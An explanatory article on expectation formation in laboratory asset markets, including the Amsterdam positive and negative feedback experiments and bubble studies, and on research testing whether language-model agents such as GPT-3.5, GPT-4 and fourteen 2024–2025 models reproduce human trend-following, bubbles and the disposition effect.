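# Whether language-model agents reproduce human biases in forecasting and asset-market experiments

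## How people form expectations in laboratory markets

Expectation formation is how a person or computer program arrives at a forecast of a price, an inflation rate or another economic quantity. Economists study it partly by inviting people, often students, into small artificial markets in the laboratory, paying them for forecasting or trading well, and comparing the results with theory. People in these markets tend to extend recent price movements into the future, and in some designs they drive prices to many times what the asset is worth. Since 2024 researchers have run the same experiments with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of people. Whether the models reproduce human errors depends on the errors in question and on how closely the two kinds of experiment match.

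### What rational expectations requires

An investor buys shares today because she expects their price to rise. A pig farmer decides how many animals to raise months before he knows what they will sell for. Both act on forecasts, and in each market the participants' combined actions determine the price they were trying to forecast. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, call such a market an expectations feedback system, in which past prices shape forecasts and forecasts shape the next price.

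Expectations can feed back into prices positively or negatively, depending on the market. If most investors expect a share to rise, they buy it and it rises, which is positive feedback. If most farmers expect pork to be expensive, they raise more pigs, and the extra pork lowers the price. This is negative feedback, and economists call the resulting price swings the hog cycle.

Since John Muth's work in 1961 and Robert Lucas's in 1972, economists have usually assumed that people have rational expectations, meaning that everyone's forecast is the best possible given how the market works, including what everyone else will do. Forecasts can still be wrong, but only because of chance events, so the errors average zero and show no pattern that a better forecaster could have used.

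Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2011), in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets*, note that to form rational expectations a person would need to know the precise equations of her market and the expectations of the others in it. Milton Friedman offered an influential defence of the rationality assumption in 1953. He argued that traders with poor forecasts lose money to traders with good ones and eventually leave, so the survivors are rational. Herbert Simon replied a few years later that people lack the information and the computing power for this and use rules of thumb instead.

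Data from real markets rarely settle disputes about how people form expectations, because economists seldom see what traders expected and cannot be sure what a share was really worth. In the laboratory, they can record expectations and set the asset's value themselves. The cleanest design is the learning-to-forecast experiment, which Ramon Marimon, Shyam Sunder and their co-authors introduced in 1993. Participants only submit forecasts. A computer calculates the trades that would be optimal if each forecast were right, and then the resulting price. If the price moves away from the asset's value, the error comes from the forecasts rather than from trading mistakes.

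### Six forecasters and two kinds of feedback

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment run at the University of Amsterdam in February 2003. In it, 78 people, mostly students of economics and related subjects, forecast the price of an unnamed product for 50 rounds. The researchers split them into thirteen groups of six, each forming its own market. In six markets, the participants advised importers, who brought in more of the product when they expected a high price, so high forecasts lowered the price. In the other seven, they advised traders, who bought more when they expected a high price, so high forecasts raised it.

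Participants read a description of the market in words, without the equations, and could work out the direction of the feedback from it. They could see all past prices, their own past forecasts and their own earnings, but not the others' forecasts or how many others there were. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) explain in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, an earlier account of the same experiment, that they withheld the equations because participants could have used the supply and demand curves to find the equilibrium price before the market began. A perfect forecast earned half a euro. The payment fell with the square of the error, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing.

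The two price equations are:

Positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise

Negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

The noise is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The equilibrium price in both markets is 60, meaning that if everyone forecasts 60, the price will be 60 plus the noise. Before the noise is added, the price is 20/21 as far from 60 as the average forecast is. It is on the same side of 60 as the average forecast under positive feedback and on the opposite side under negative feedback.

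If the six forecasts average 50, the price without noise is 20/21 × 53, or about 50.5, under positive feedback and 20/21 × 73, or about 69.5, under negative feedback. A participant who forecast 50 is off by about 0.5 in the positive market and earns almost the full reward, but is off by about 19.5 in the negative market and earns nothing.

In the positive market, knowing the equilibrium price is little use if the others do not act on it. If five people forecast 50 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 52.1. The five earn about 91% of the maximum, while the sixth, who forecast the equilibrium price, misses by 7.9 and earns nothing. The sixth forecasts like a fundamentalist, who expects the price to equal its fundamental value, here 60, whatever the others do. Someone with rational expectations, by contrast, takes the others into account, and would forecast 50.6 if she knew that the other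 five would forecast 50. The two forecasts coincide only when everybody is rational and knows that everybody else is. The example also counts against Friedman's argument, since the fundamentalist is the one who earns nothing.

The simplest forecast is the last price. If all six participants use it, the gap between the price and 60 shrinks to 20/21 of its size each round in both markets, and so halves in about 14 rounds. From a price of 50, the positive market rises to 50.5 and then 50.9, while the negative market jumps to 69.5, back to 50.9, then to 68.6, in ever smaller swings. Because the multiplier is below one, simple forecasting eventually leads to 60. The researchers wanted it close to one so that this would take long enough for them to watch people learn.

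Real participants did much better than this in one market and worse in the other. Under negative feedback, the price fluctuated for a few rounds and then settled at 60, in most groups well before round ten. Anufriev and colleagues found that its standard deviation after the first five rounds was below 1 in four of the six groups. In the calmest group it was 0.57, barely more than the noise alone would produce. Rational expectations would have predicted these markets well, apart from the opening rounds.

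Under positive feedback, none of the seven groups settled at the equilibrium price of 60 within the 50 rounds. In four of them the price swung slowly, with standard deviations between 2.6 and 7.0 even after the first twenty rounds. Prices in the other three were stable, with standard deviations below 1, but 60 lay outside the range in which they moved. The opening guesses seem to have mattered a good deal. The three stable groups all started within 20 of the equilibrium, and both groups that started further away swung strongly. A single extreme forecast could also disrupt a market for a long time, whereas it had little lasting effect under negative feedback.

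These swings are odd because the participants agreed closely with one another. Under positive feedback, at least four of the six were typically forecasting within 5% of the price by the fourth round, compared with the eighth under negative feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues described the positive markets as having "fast coordination" and "slow convergence", and the negative markets as having slow coordination and fast convergence. They also thought that most of the swings were dying down and that prices might have settled at 60 in a longer experiment. Even if they are right, the two kinds of market behaved very differently over fifty rounds, whereas theories in which people re-estimate a model of the market as data come in predict convergence in both.

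### An asset market with a hidden ceiling

*Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2008) reports the experiment that produced the famous bubbles, and came out a year before the published version of the Amsterdam feedback study. Six participants again forecast for 50 rounds and earned money for accuracy, this time as advisers to pension funds that could hold either a risky asset or cash. Cash paid 5% interest a round, and the asset paid an average dividend of 3 guilders. Participants knew both figures, so they could calculate the fundamental value, the price that the dividends and the interest rate justify, which is 3 divided by 0.05, or 60.

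The price followed from the forecasts by this rule:

price now = (average forecast of the next round's price + 3) / 1.05

A buyer who can earn 5% on cash will pay no more for the asset today than the sum of its expected next price and its dividend, divided by 1.05. Dividing by 1.05 is the same as multiplying by 20/21, so this is the positive-feedback equation again, without the noise. But participants now had to forecast the price two steps beyond the last one they had seen, because the current price depended on the forecasts they were submitting. The instructions suggested that the first two prices would probably lie between 0 and 100. Forecasts were capped at 1,000, but participants learned this only if they tried to enter a higher number.

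Bubbles formed in five of the six markets. Prices rose to as much as fifteen times the fundamental value of 60, until forecasts reached the ceiling of 1,000. The trend then reversed and the market crashed, but the price did not settle at 60.

Economic theory allows for a rational bubble, in which the gap between the price and its fundamental value grows at exactly the rate of interest. Holders then gain as much from the rising price as they give up in dividends, and the expectation that the growth will continue is correct if everybody shares it. The human bubbles grew faster than this. At an interest rate of 5% a round, a price that starts 15 above the fundamental value needs more than 80 rounds to reach 900, and the experiment lasted 50. Hommes and colleagues concluded that the bubbles were inconsistent with rational expectations and attributed them to trend chasing.

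The same equation produced gentle swings in one experiment and explosive ones in the other, and the arithmetic of trend following suggests part of the reason. Suppose everyone forecasts the last price plus some multiple of the last price change. With the multiplier of 20/21, the price settles if that multiple is below 1.05, and above it the swings grow without limit. Someone who forecasts one round ahead and expects the last change to repeat uses a multiple of 1, just below the threshold, while someone who forecasts two rounds ahead and expects the change to repeat twice uses a multiple of 2, far above it. The ceiling on forecasts also mattered. In an earlier series from the same laboratory, with the same timing but forecasts limited to 100, prices swung up and down but large bubbles had no room to form.

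Bubbles also form in larger groups, where one or two confused people carry less weight than they do in a group of six. In *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2016) repeated the design with 21 to 32 people in each market, so purely individual errors should have cancelled out. Large bubbles formed in six of the seven markets, and faster than in the small groups. *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, a working paper from the University of Amsterdam, reports markets run three times with the same design, while varying how much participants knew about the fundamental value. Sizeable bubbles appeared under every condition and did not go away with repetition.

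Nobody in these markets can lose money by buying an overpriced asset, because participants only forecast prices. To see whether this explains the mispricing, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, in *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-forecast and Optimise Experiments*, had some participants only forecast, others only choose how much to buy or sell, and others do both. Prices strayed from the fundamental value in all three cases, and strayed further when people traded.

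### A market in which people trade

Asset-market experiments, in which participants buy and sell for themselves, have a longer history. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the classic one in 1988. Small groups traded an asset for a limited number of periods, and it paid a random dividend after each one. Everyone knew the odds. The asset's fundamental value fell after each payment because fewer dividends remained, but its price rose far above that value and collapsed towards the end. Prices followed the same pattern in later classroom versions with 244 to 310 students, who saw the fundamental value every round.

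Researchers who test language models have mostly used a later version of this design in which a share's fundamental value stays constant. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a market that runs for 30 rounds, with each trader starting with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. Each round, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, 0.7 on average, and cash earns 5%. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

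A share is therefore worth 14 in every round. In the last round, it brings in 0.7 on average plus the 14 buy-back, for a total of 14.7. Since 14 held in cash at 5% interest also grows to 14.7, a risk-neutral trader should pay 14 for the share. If the price will be 14 in the last round, the same calculation gives 14 for the round before it, and so on back to the first. Because the value is constant, a bubble in this market can't be blamed on the difficulty of following a falling value, a possible explanation for the bubbles in the 1988 experiments.

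Traders submit their orders at the same time in a call auction, and the market clears once at a single price. They also forecast the price in the current round and two, five and ten rounds ahead, so that researchers can check their forecasts separately from their trades.

Henning and colleagues ran nineteen such markets with people recruited from the students and staff of the California Institute of Technology and from an online panel. The average human price had a mean squared distance of about 430 from the share's value of 14. This is a typical gap of nearly 21, more than the share was worth. The price was also on average 1.54 higher than traders had just predicted. People in these markets overpaid for an asset whose value they could calculate, and still underestimated how much others would overpay.

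Prices can be wrong for more reasons in the call market than in a learning-to-forecast market, because a trader may forecast sensibly but trade badly, or knowingly buy above 14 in the hope of reselling for more. *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* found flat bubbles, in which the price stays too high, in the call market and cycles of boom and bust in the forecasting market. A language model that behaves like people in one of these designs may not do so in the other.

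### The rules people use

Researchers had each person's forecasts for every round, so they could look for a rule that would have produced them. A few simple rules turn up repeatedly. The table shows what each would forecast for a participant in the Amsterdam feedback experiment who has seen the price rise from 52 to 55 and whose own last forecast was 54.

| Rule | How the forecast comes about | Forecast |
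|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | Always the fundamental value | 60 |
| Naive | The last price | 55 |
| Adaptive | The last forecast, moved part of the way (here 65%) towards the last price | 54.65 |
| Trend following | The last price plus a multiple (here 0.67) of the last change | 57 |
| Anchoring and adjustment | The midpoint between the fundamental value and the last price, plus the last change | 60.5 |

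Most people use a blend, which economists capture in what they call the first-order rule:

forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + c × (last price − the price before it)

The person puts weight a on the last price, weight b on her own last forecast, and the remaining weight on the equilibrium price. Without a trend term, she is a fundamentalist if a and b are both zero and naive if a is one. The trend coefficient, c, is positive if she expects the latest price change to continue and negative if she expects it to reverse.

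Heemeijer and colleagues estimated a forecasting rule for each participant. A linear rule that looks back no more than three rounds fitted 71 of the 78 participants, and the first-order rule was enough for 40 of them. The two kinds of market differed in the trend coefficient. Under positive feedback, it was clearly different from zero for 15 of the 21 people whom the first-order rule described, ranging from 0.28 to 0.97. Under negative feedback, it was clearly different from zero for only 3 of 19 people, two of whom expected trends to reverse. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), which uses the human data as a benchmark for language models, reports an average coefficient of 0.67 under positive feedback and 0 under negative feedback.

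An average trend coefficient of 0.67 does not by itself explain the long swings. If all six participants added exactly 0.67 of the last change to the last price, the price would approach 60 faster than under naive forecasting. At 0.97, the top of the range, the price would instead rise and fall in waves of almost 30 rounds, weakening by only about 4% per round, which looks much more like the human markets. The participants with the strongest trend coefficients, and the occasional wild forecast that gave them a trend to follow, probably caused much of the swings. A group of language models could therefore match the human average and still produce a much calmer market if all of them were close to that average.

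People switch between forecasting rules over time. In a heuristic switching model, an idea that goes back to William Brock and Cars Hommes in 1997, they move towards whichever rule has lately forecast best. After every round, the model scores each rule by its squared error, giving older errors less weight. Some people keep their rule out of inertia, and the rest choose among all the rules, with more of them choosing the rules with better scores. Three parameters set how quickly old errors fade, how strong the inertia is, and how sharply people respond to differences in scores.

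The example in the table shows why people come to use different forecasting rules in the two markets. Suppose most participants follow the trend and the average forecast is 57. Under positive feedback the price is 57.1. The trend followers have missed by 0.1, the naive forecasters by 2.1 and the fundamentalists by 2.9, so more people take up trend following and the trend continues. Under negative feedback the same forecasts would give a price of 62.9. The trend followers would miss by 5.9, about twice as much as the fundamentalists, and would have reason to stop. When Anufriev and colleagues fitted a switching model to the Amsterdam data, an adaptive rule became dominant in the negative markets and a trend-following rule in the positive ones.

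Switching also explains why groups under identical rules ended up in different places in the earlier series with the lower ceiling. Prices settled at the fundamental value in some groups, kept swinging in others, and swung less and less in the rest. A group that starts with adaptive forecasts creates a stable price, in which adaptive forecasts do well, while a group whose majority starts by extrapolating creates trends that reward extrapolation. Anufriev and Hommes fitted their model to twenty such markets and found that it forecast prices better than rational expectations or any other single rule shared by everyone, including in data they had not used for the fitting. The result on unused data is the more important test, because the model has three adjustable numbers and the rational benchmark has none. A single run of a market is weak evidence in any comparison with language models, since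 the same six forecasters might have ended up with a different price pattern.

### Underreaction and overreaction

In all of these markets, most of the news comes from the participants' own forecasts. Economists also give people forecasting tasks in which the news comes from outside, and measure how much they revise their forecasts in response. People underreact when they revise too little and overreact when they revise too much.

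Whether a forecast overreacts to a shock depends on persistence, the share of the shock that carries over into the next period. Suppose a series normally stands at 100, half of any shock carries over, and the series has just jumped to 110. The best forecast for the next period is 105, so a forecast of 102 underreacts, and a forecast of 109 overreacts by treating most of the jump as lasting. If the whole shock carried over, the best forecast would be 110, and 109 would underreact slightly. Because the size of a revision alone cannot reveal overreaction, economists use a regression to test whether people's revisions predict their later errors. Trend following is related to overreaction, but in a positive-feedback market the exaggerated forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

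### Putting a language model in a participant's seat

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation of it, so it can take part in a market experiment where people read instructions and type numbers. The researchers write a program to run the experiment. Each round, the program sends a text prompt to each of six agents and waits for their forecasts. It then puts the average forecast into the price equation, calculates everyone's earnings and starts the next round. Each agent is a separate conversation, often with the same model, and has no access to the other five.

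The prompt opens with the instructions, which researchers keep as close as they can to those the human participants read. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tell the model that it advises an importer, that several other importers each have an adviser, and that its earnings depend on the accuracy of its forecasts, though no money is actually paid. People saw past prices as a graph and a table, while the model receives them as a list of numbers or a plain-text table. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the pension-fund market with its hidden ceiling. It adds a note about the limit of 1,000 to the instructions only after an agent has tried to exceed it, as the original experimenters did with people.

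Some choices have no counterpart in the human experiment. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the program sends it again, so researchers have to set its memory, the number of its own earlier answers it sees when it makes the next forecast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried memories of 1, 3 and 5 answers, and Saxena and colleagues mostly used 2. In both studies the agents always receive the full list of past prices and of their own past forecasts, so the memory setting adds the reasoning they gave at the time. In the call market, Henning and colleagues instead let each agent write notes to itself at the end of a round and read them at the start of the next.

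Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Near zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time it sees the same prompt, and at 1 its replies vary. Six copies of one model differ only through this randomness and the slightly different histories it gives them, so temperature provides the variation that in human experiments comes from differences in participants' education, temper and attention.

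Finally, researchers choose how much the model thinks before it answers. A language model writes its reply in order, and what it has already written affects what comes next. Both forecasting studies therefore ask for a short explanation before the number, which also lets researchers compare the explanation with the forecast. Developers have trained newer reasoning models to work through a problem at length in intermediate text before they reply, without being prompted. Many of these models have a setting for how much effort to spend, which Saxena and colleagues left at medium. A reasoning model that divides 3 by 0.05 in its intermediate text has calculated the fundamental value of 60 before it makes its first forecast.

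## The view that language models forecast like people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including market reports, investors' discussions and histories of past crashes. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, suggest that the models absorb human habits of thought along with the language. On this view, a model that expects a rising price to keep rising has learned to do so from people, and economists can use such models as surrogates for human participants in surveys and experiments. The models only have to match people more closely than the assumption of rational expectations does.

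Leland Bybee, an economist, began work on the idea when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In a talk on the website of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, he points out that economists cannot observe what people expect, and that assuming rational expectations removes the need to observe them. He gave GPT-3.5 about 300 *Wall Street Journal* headlines a month and asked, for each one, whether a measure such as industrial production or the S&P 500 stock index would go up or down. The monthly totals moved closely with surveys of investors and professional forecasters.

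Shared mistakes are better evidence that a model forecasts like people than agreement with surveys, because anyone who reads the news sensibly might agree with the surveys. Investors tend to be hopeful when share prices are high relative to dividends, although the returns that follow are usually low. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. Its explanations suggest this was because it expected good news about companies to raise share prices later, when prices would normally have risen as soon as the news came out.

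In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), John Horton proposed more broadly that models could stand in for people in economic experiments. His agents preferred the status quo, for example, as people do. But in both Bybee's work and Horton's, forecasts don't affect the outcomes they predict. A model might reproduce people's opinions about the news and still behave differently when six copies of it set a price together.

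### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the Amsterdam markets

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested this in March and April 2024 by rerunning the Amsterdam feedback experiment with groups of six agents, each group using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The results below come mainly from agents that saw their last three answers and ran at a temperature of 1. Agents that saw only their latest answer behaved much less like people.

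| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback: rounds until the price settles at 60 | About 10 | About 25 | 10 to 15 |
| Positive feedback: path of the price | Slow swings in some groups, a steady price away from 60 in others | Large swings, slower than people's | Settles quickly, slightly above 60 |
| Trend coefficient, negative feedback | 0 on average | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
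| Trend coefficient, positive feedback | 0.67 on average | Higher than people's | Close to people's |

GPT-3.5's prices settled slowly under negative feedback, which looks like the result of naive forecasting. They jumped from one side of 60 to the other, and the swings sometimes grew before they died down. People stop forecasting naively within a few rounds.

In the negative-feedback market, rational expectations, which predicts a price of 60, describes people better than GPT-3.5 does. The theory fits people after about ten rounds, while the GPT-3.5 agents' prices were still swinging at round 20. GPT-4 reached the predicted price no sooner than people did. The models describe people better than the theory only under positive feedback, where people did not settle at 60. There, GPT-3.5's prices swung, as they did in four of the human groups, and GPT-4's were steady but slightly wrong, as in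 the other three. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the models with people by their price paths, settling times and forecasting rules. They did not calculate whether the models' prices were closer to the human prices than a flat line at 60 would be.

The trend coefficients are better evidence for the view. The researchers fitted the first-order rule to each agent, as Heemeijer and colleagues had done for each person, and left out the opening rounds before the forecasts converged. Both models followed trends under positive feedback and ignored them under negative feedback at nearly all the settings where the researchers could estimate the rule. Since each model is the same in both markets, the difference comes from the instructions and the prices, as it did in the human experiment.

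The GPT-4 group had the same average trend coefficient as people but a much calmer market, a combination that the arithmetic in the last section allowed for. The six copies of a model were more alike than the six people in a human group. Under positive feedback, people fell into two clusters. One added the trend to the last price, and the other also gave weight to their own previous forecasts. The agents had no separate cluster of the first kind. Under negative feedback, people were scattered and the agents clustered together. The paper is inconsistent about where they clustered. Its results section describes all of these agents as naive, but its discussion describes them as less naive than people and more obstinate, meaning more likely to stick to their own last forecast.

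The researchers suggest widening the spread by giving agents different demographic backgrounds, political values or attitudes to risk. They also ask which people the models represent, since other studies have found that the models lean towards Western and left-wing opinions.

One GPT-3.5 market shows how a bubble among such agents can end. In round 36, the price was rising and the agents expected it to keep rising. In round 38, agent 5 lowered its forecast a little, which slowed the rise. In round 39, agent 6 forecast a price 2.5 euros lower than the round before, and the rise stopped. Agent 6 explained this forecast by writing that the upward trend was continuing and the price would go higher.

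When one of the six agents changes its forecast, the average moves by a sixth as much, here about 0.4 euros. That was enough because a high price in this market lasts only while the agents forecast a still higher one. To keep the price at 80, the six must forecast 81 on average, and to raise it they must forecast more than that. In round 41 most of the agents were still writing hopefully while lowering their forecasts. Agent 3 was the exception, and gave the falling price as its reason. Eventually all six followed the price down, and it was still falling when the market closed.

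Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute agent 6's number to the randomness of a high temperature setting. People make mistakes too, and a single odd forecast could disrupt the human markets for a long time, so an accidental crash could also happen among people. But the written reasoning did not predict the forecast at the turning point, which limits how much of the bubble the agents' writing can explain.

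Readers have placed this experiment on both sides of the debate. Slides on the Dallas Fed's website about herding among language models group it with studies that found models more rational than people, not with those that found inherited human biases. The researchers claim only that the agents were boundedly rational, meaning that they used workable rules of thumb. In 2026, three of them, with Saxena and colleagues, wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell the two kinds of feedback apart but showed little variety. They also found that some newer models, but not all, came closer to human behavior than rational expectations does.

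### Twenty copies of a model in a call market

Ouyang and Sui report the largest body of evidence for human-like behaviour, from markets in which the agents trade as well as forecast. They used fourteen models released in 2024 and 2025, most of which have since been superseded. Each market had 20 agents on one model, or 24 agents split evenly between two models, and ran for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. The share paid the same dividends as in Henning and colleagues' experiment and was worth 14 throughout. The prompt gave the agents this value and the calculation behind it. Before each order, the agents wrote notes on their plans and lessons, then forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead. A forecast within 2.5 of the actual price earned a bonus.

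The average price across all the markets rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell, with the heaviest trading near the peak. Human markets have often followed this pattern since the 1988 experiment.

Ouyang and Sui regressed each agent's expected return on the price changes of the last four rounds to see how the agents formed their forecasts. A positive coefficient means that agents expected prices to keep moving in the same direction. The estimates here allow for differences between agents, rounds and markets.

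| Past price change | Forecast for current round | Two rounds ahead | Five rounds ahead | Ten rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.121 | 0.347 | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| One round earlier | 0.212 | 0.413 | 0.488 | 0.380 |
| Two rounds earlier | 0.182 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| Three rounds earlier | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.128 | −0.081 |

When the price rose 10% more in the latest round, an agent's forecast of the return over the next ten rounds was about 4.4 percentage points higher. An agent that trusted the value of 14 would expect a price above it to fall back. Ouyang and Sui stress that agents extrapolate more the further ahead they look, with the effect of the latest price change rising from 0.121 to 0.608. But the 0.608 is estimated without controls for round and market, and with those controls the effect stops growing beyond five rounds ahead.

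They also compare the smaller weight on older price changes with the way human memory fades. A simpler explanation, at least in part, is that the prompt in their appendix lists the prices of only the last three rounds, from which an agent can work out two price changes. The agent could learn of older prices only from its own notes.

The regression also relates forecasts to past prices, not to forecast errors, so it cannot show whether extrapolating was a mistake. Where prices keep rising for a while, a forecaster who extrapolates a round or two ahead may be right, though this is less likely over ten rounds, since the average price came back down. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of a mistake, using real shares rather than an artificial market. Models shown a company's past returns expected the trend to continue,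 whereas in the data the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. This bias was hard to remove, and the models' ranges of likely returns were too narrow, another fault they share with people.

Ouyang and Sui also looked for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. An agent was about 4 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above its average purchase price, and 3.3 points more likely once the researchers controlled for its price forecasts. They call the effect pronounced, though it is modest.

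Selling at a gain may not be a bias. The researchers set the purchase price of each agent's original four shares at 14. For an agent that has bought nothing since, a gain means a price above 14, and a trader who knows that the share is worth 14 ought to sell then. Controlling for forecasts accounts for agents that sell because they expect the price to fall, but not for agents that compare the price with the share's value of 14. To tell a bias from sensible selling, the experiment would need agents whose purchase price differs from the share's value for reasons unrelated to the market, for instance because the researchers gave them shares at different recorded prices.

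The agents were less like people in their trading. An expected return 10 percentage points higher made an agent about 5 points more likely to be a net buyer if the forecast was for the current round, and about 2 points more likely if it was for ten rounds ahead. Research on retail investors has found that their portfolios respond surprisingly little to their stated expectations, which Ouyang and Sui attribute to inertia, trading costs and inattention. An agent has none of these, and it writes its forecast and its order in the same reply, so the forecast is part of the text from which it produces the order. It is unclear how much tighter the link is among agents, because the research on investors measures portfolio shares and the agent result measures whether an agent bought. The difference matters when models are used as surrogates for people, because people with the same beliefs would trade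 on them less.

Ouyang and Sui reproduced a well-known market-level finding from 1988 that the next price tends to be higher when bids outnumber offers. Each extra bid was associated with a price rise of 0.008 to 0.018, depending on which other factors they controlled for. This pattern is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than the extrapolation is, because any traders who raise their bids after failing to buy would produce it. The agents also traded more in rounds where their forecasts differed more, as in human markets.

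The agents' notes suggest why some agents paid more than 14 for a share they knew was worth 14. The researchers used another model, from DeepSeek, to score the notes from 0 to 1 on twenty patterns of reasoning. In rounds with a price above 14, the score for planning to resell at a higher price was about 0.21 higher than in other rounds, and the score for following momentum was about 0.18 higher. People in laboratory bubbles may also knowingly overpay, though researchers can only infer that they do.

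### Which models the averages describe

All these estimates pool the fourteen models, which priced the share very differently. The table gives the typical gap between the price and 14 in markets where all the agents ran on the same model, calculated as the square root of the mean squared gap.

| Model | Typical gap from 14 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.6 |
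| Grok 3 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

Six of the fourteen models kept the price within 0.6 of the share's value. When the price is 14 in every round, there are no price changes to extrapolate and no gains to realize, so such markets add almost nothing to the estimates of extrapolation and the disposition effect. The coefficients mostly describe the models that moved the price, and they don't show whether ten models extrapolate or three do so strongly.

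Ouyang and Sui reply that the patterns appear at every level of mispricing and that no single outlier drives them, but they don't publish the estimates by model that readers would need to check this. They also argue that the models would differ less if they were only reproducing a story about bubbles from their training text, because all of them would reproduce much the same one.

The differences between models also count against the inheritance argument. All fourteen learned from vast amounts of human writing, but only eight strayed noticeably from 14. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 come from the same company and model family, yet Llama 3.1 did worst of all and Llama 3.3 was nearly perfect. Ouyang and Sui credit changes in architecture and in instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Models may learn to chase trends from human text, but whether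 they do so depends on something else.

Even the worst models do not reach human levels. In a similar but longer market, the typical gap for people was nearly 21, about twice that of Llama 3.1. Henning and colleagues, who ran that market, drew the opposite conclusion from their own agents in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025). A model's record in one market is also a poor guide to its behavior in another. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst here but formed no bubble in the pension-fund market of Saxena and colleagues.

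### Two strategies for the S&P 500

Laboratory markets are one place to look for human-like forecasting, and the history of real share prices is another. Economists have long fitted heterogeneous agent models to it. Like the heuristic switching model, these let the share of traders using each rule change over time. Usually there are two groups. Trend followers add a multiple, β, of the last price change to the last price, as in the laboratory. Fundamentalists may expect the price to return only part of the way to its fundamental value:

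fundamentalist forecast = price + α × (fundamental value − price)

α is the share of the gap between price and value that a fundamentalist expects to close in the next period. Studies of this kind generally find that trend followers became more common before the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and that fundamentalists did so afterwards.

Gusella and Vicario (2025), in *Generative Agents and Expectations*, asked GPT-4o Mini to choose between the two strategies for each month from 1990 to 2020. Each query contained three numbers: the current level of the S&P 500, its level a month earlier, and a fundamental value calculated from dividends. The model replied with two weights that added up to one. The researchers ran each query 50 times and averaged the answers.

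The weight on the fundamentalist strategy was about 0.7 in the early 1990s. Trend following became dominant later in the decade and peaked just before the dot-com crash. It was strong again ahead of the financial crisis, after which the model moved back towards fundamentals. These results agree with the earlier studies, except that the model kept following the trend downwards after the dot-com crash.

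In a separate set of queries, Gusella and Vicario asked for the price that each strategy would predict and calculated α and β from the answers. They found that α fell between 0 and 1 and that β was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, which they take as further agreement with the literature. This test is easy to pass, since theory allows any α between 0 and 1 and the literature reports β of either sign. The model's α was close to 1, so its fundamentalist expected almost the whole gap between price and value to close within a month. Actual prices do not adjust that quickly, and the forecasts were too low when the index was above its fundamental value and too high when it was below.

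The comparison is also indirect, because the benchmark is a set of estimates from economists' models of investors and includes no forecasts by investors themselves. GPT-4o Mini had to divide its weight between the two strategies in those models, so it could not have shown any other way of forecasting.

### Share prices that the models have already read about

The S&P 500 is among the most written-about series in economics, and GPT-4o Mini's training text covers all of 1990 to 2020, so its forecasts may repeat the accepted story of the 2000 crash. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that the larger GPT-4o, given a date before its training text ends in October 2023, could state the level of the index from memory, on some dates exactly.

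Telling GPT-4o to forget did not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98% of the time both for quarters before the cutoff and for those between 2010 and the end of its training text, but 40% of the time for later quarters. Hiding names and dates did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from the transcript of a call with investors, even though the names, numbers, places and dates had been removed.

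Gusella and Vicario argue that the model cannot identify which phase of the market it is in, because their queries do not name the index or the date and it sees none of its earlier queries. Withholding this information makes recall harder but does not rule it out, since two consecutive monthly levels of a famous index could be enough to identify the month. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested recall in the other direction, giving the date and asking for the level. Working back from levels to a date may be much harder, particularly for a smaller model.

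Their other answer is to use prices that never occurred. Gusella and Vicario fixed the current price at 1,333, the average of the S&P 500 over the period, and varied the fundamental value by up to 600 and the previous price by up to 100 in either direction. GPT-4o Mini still used both strategies. When the price was below its fundamental value, it favoured the fundamentalist strategy whichever way the price had been moving. It switched to trend following mainly when the price was above its fundamental value and falling. This asymmetry persisted across five rewordings of the prompt, four other price levels, two lower temperatures and a switch to GPT-3.5. Gusella and Vicario acknowledge that some of the model's rules have no support in theory.

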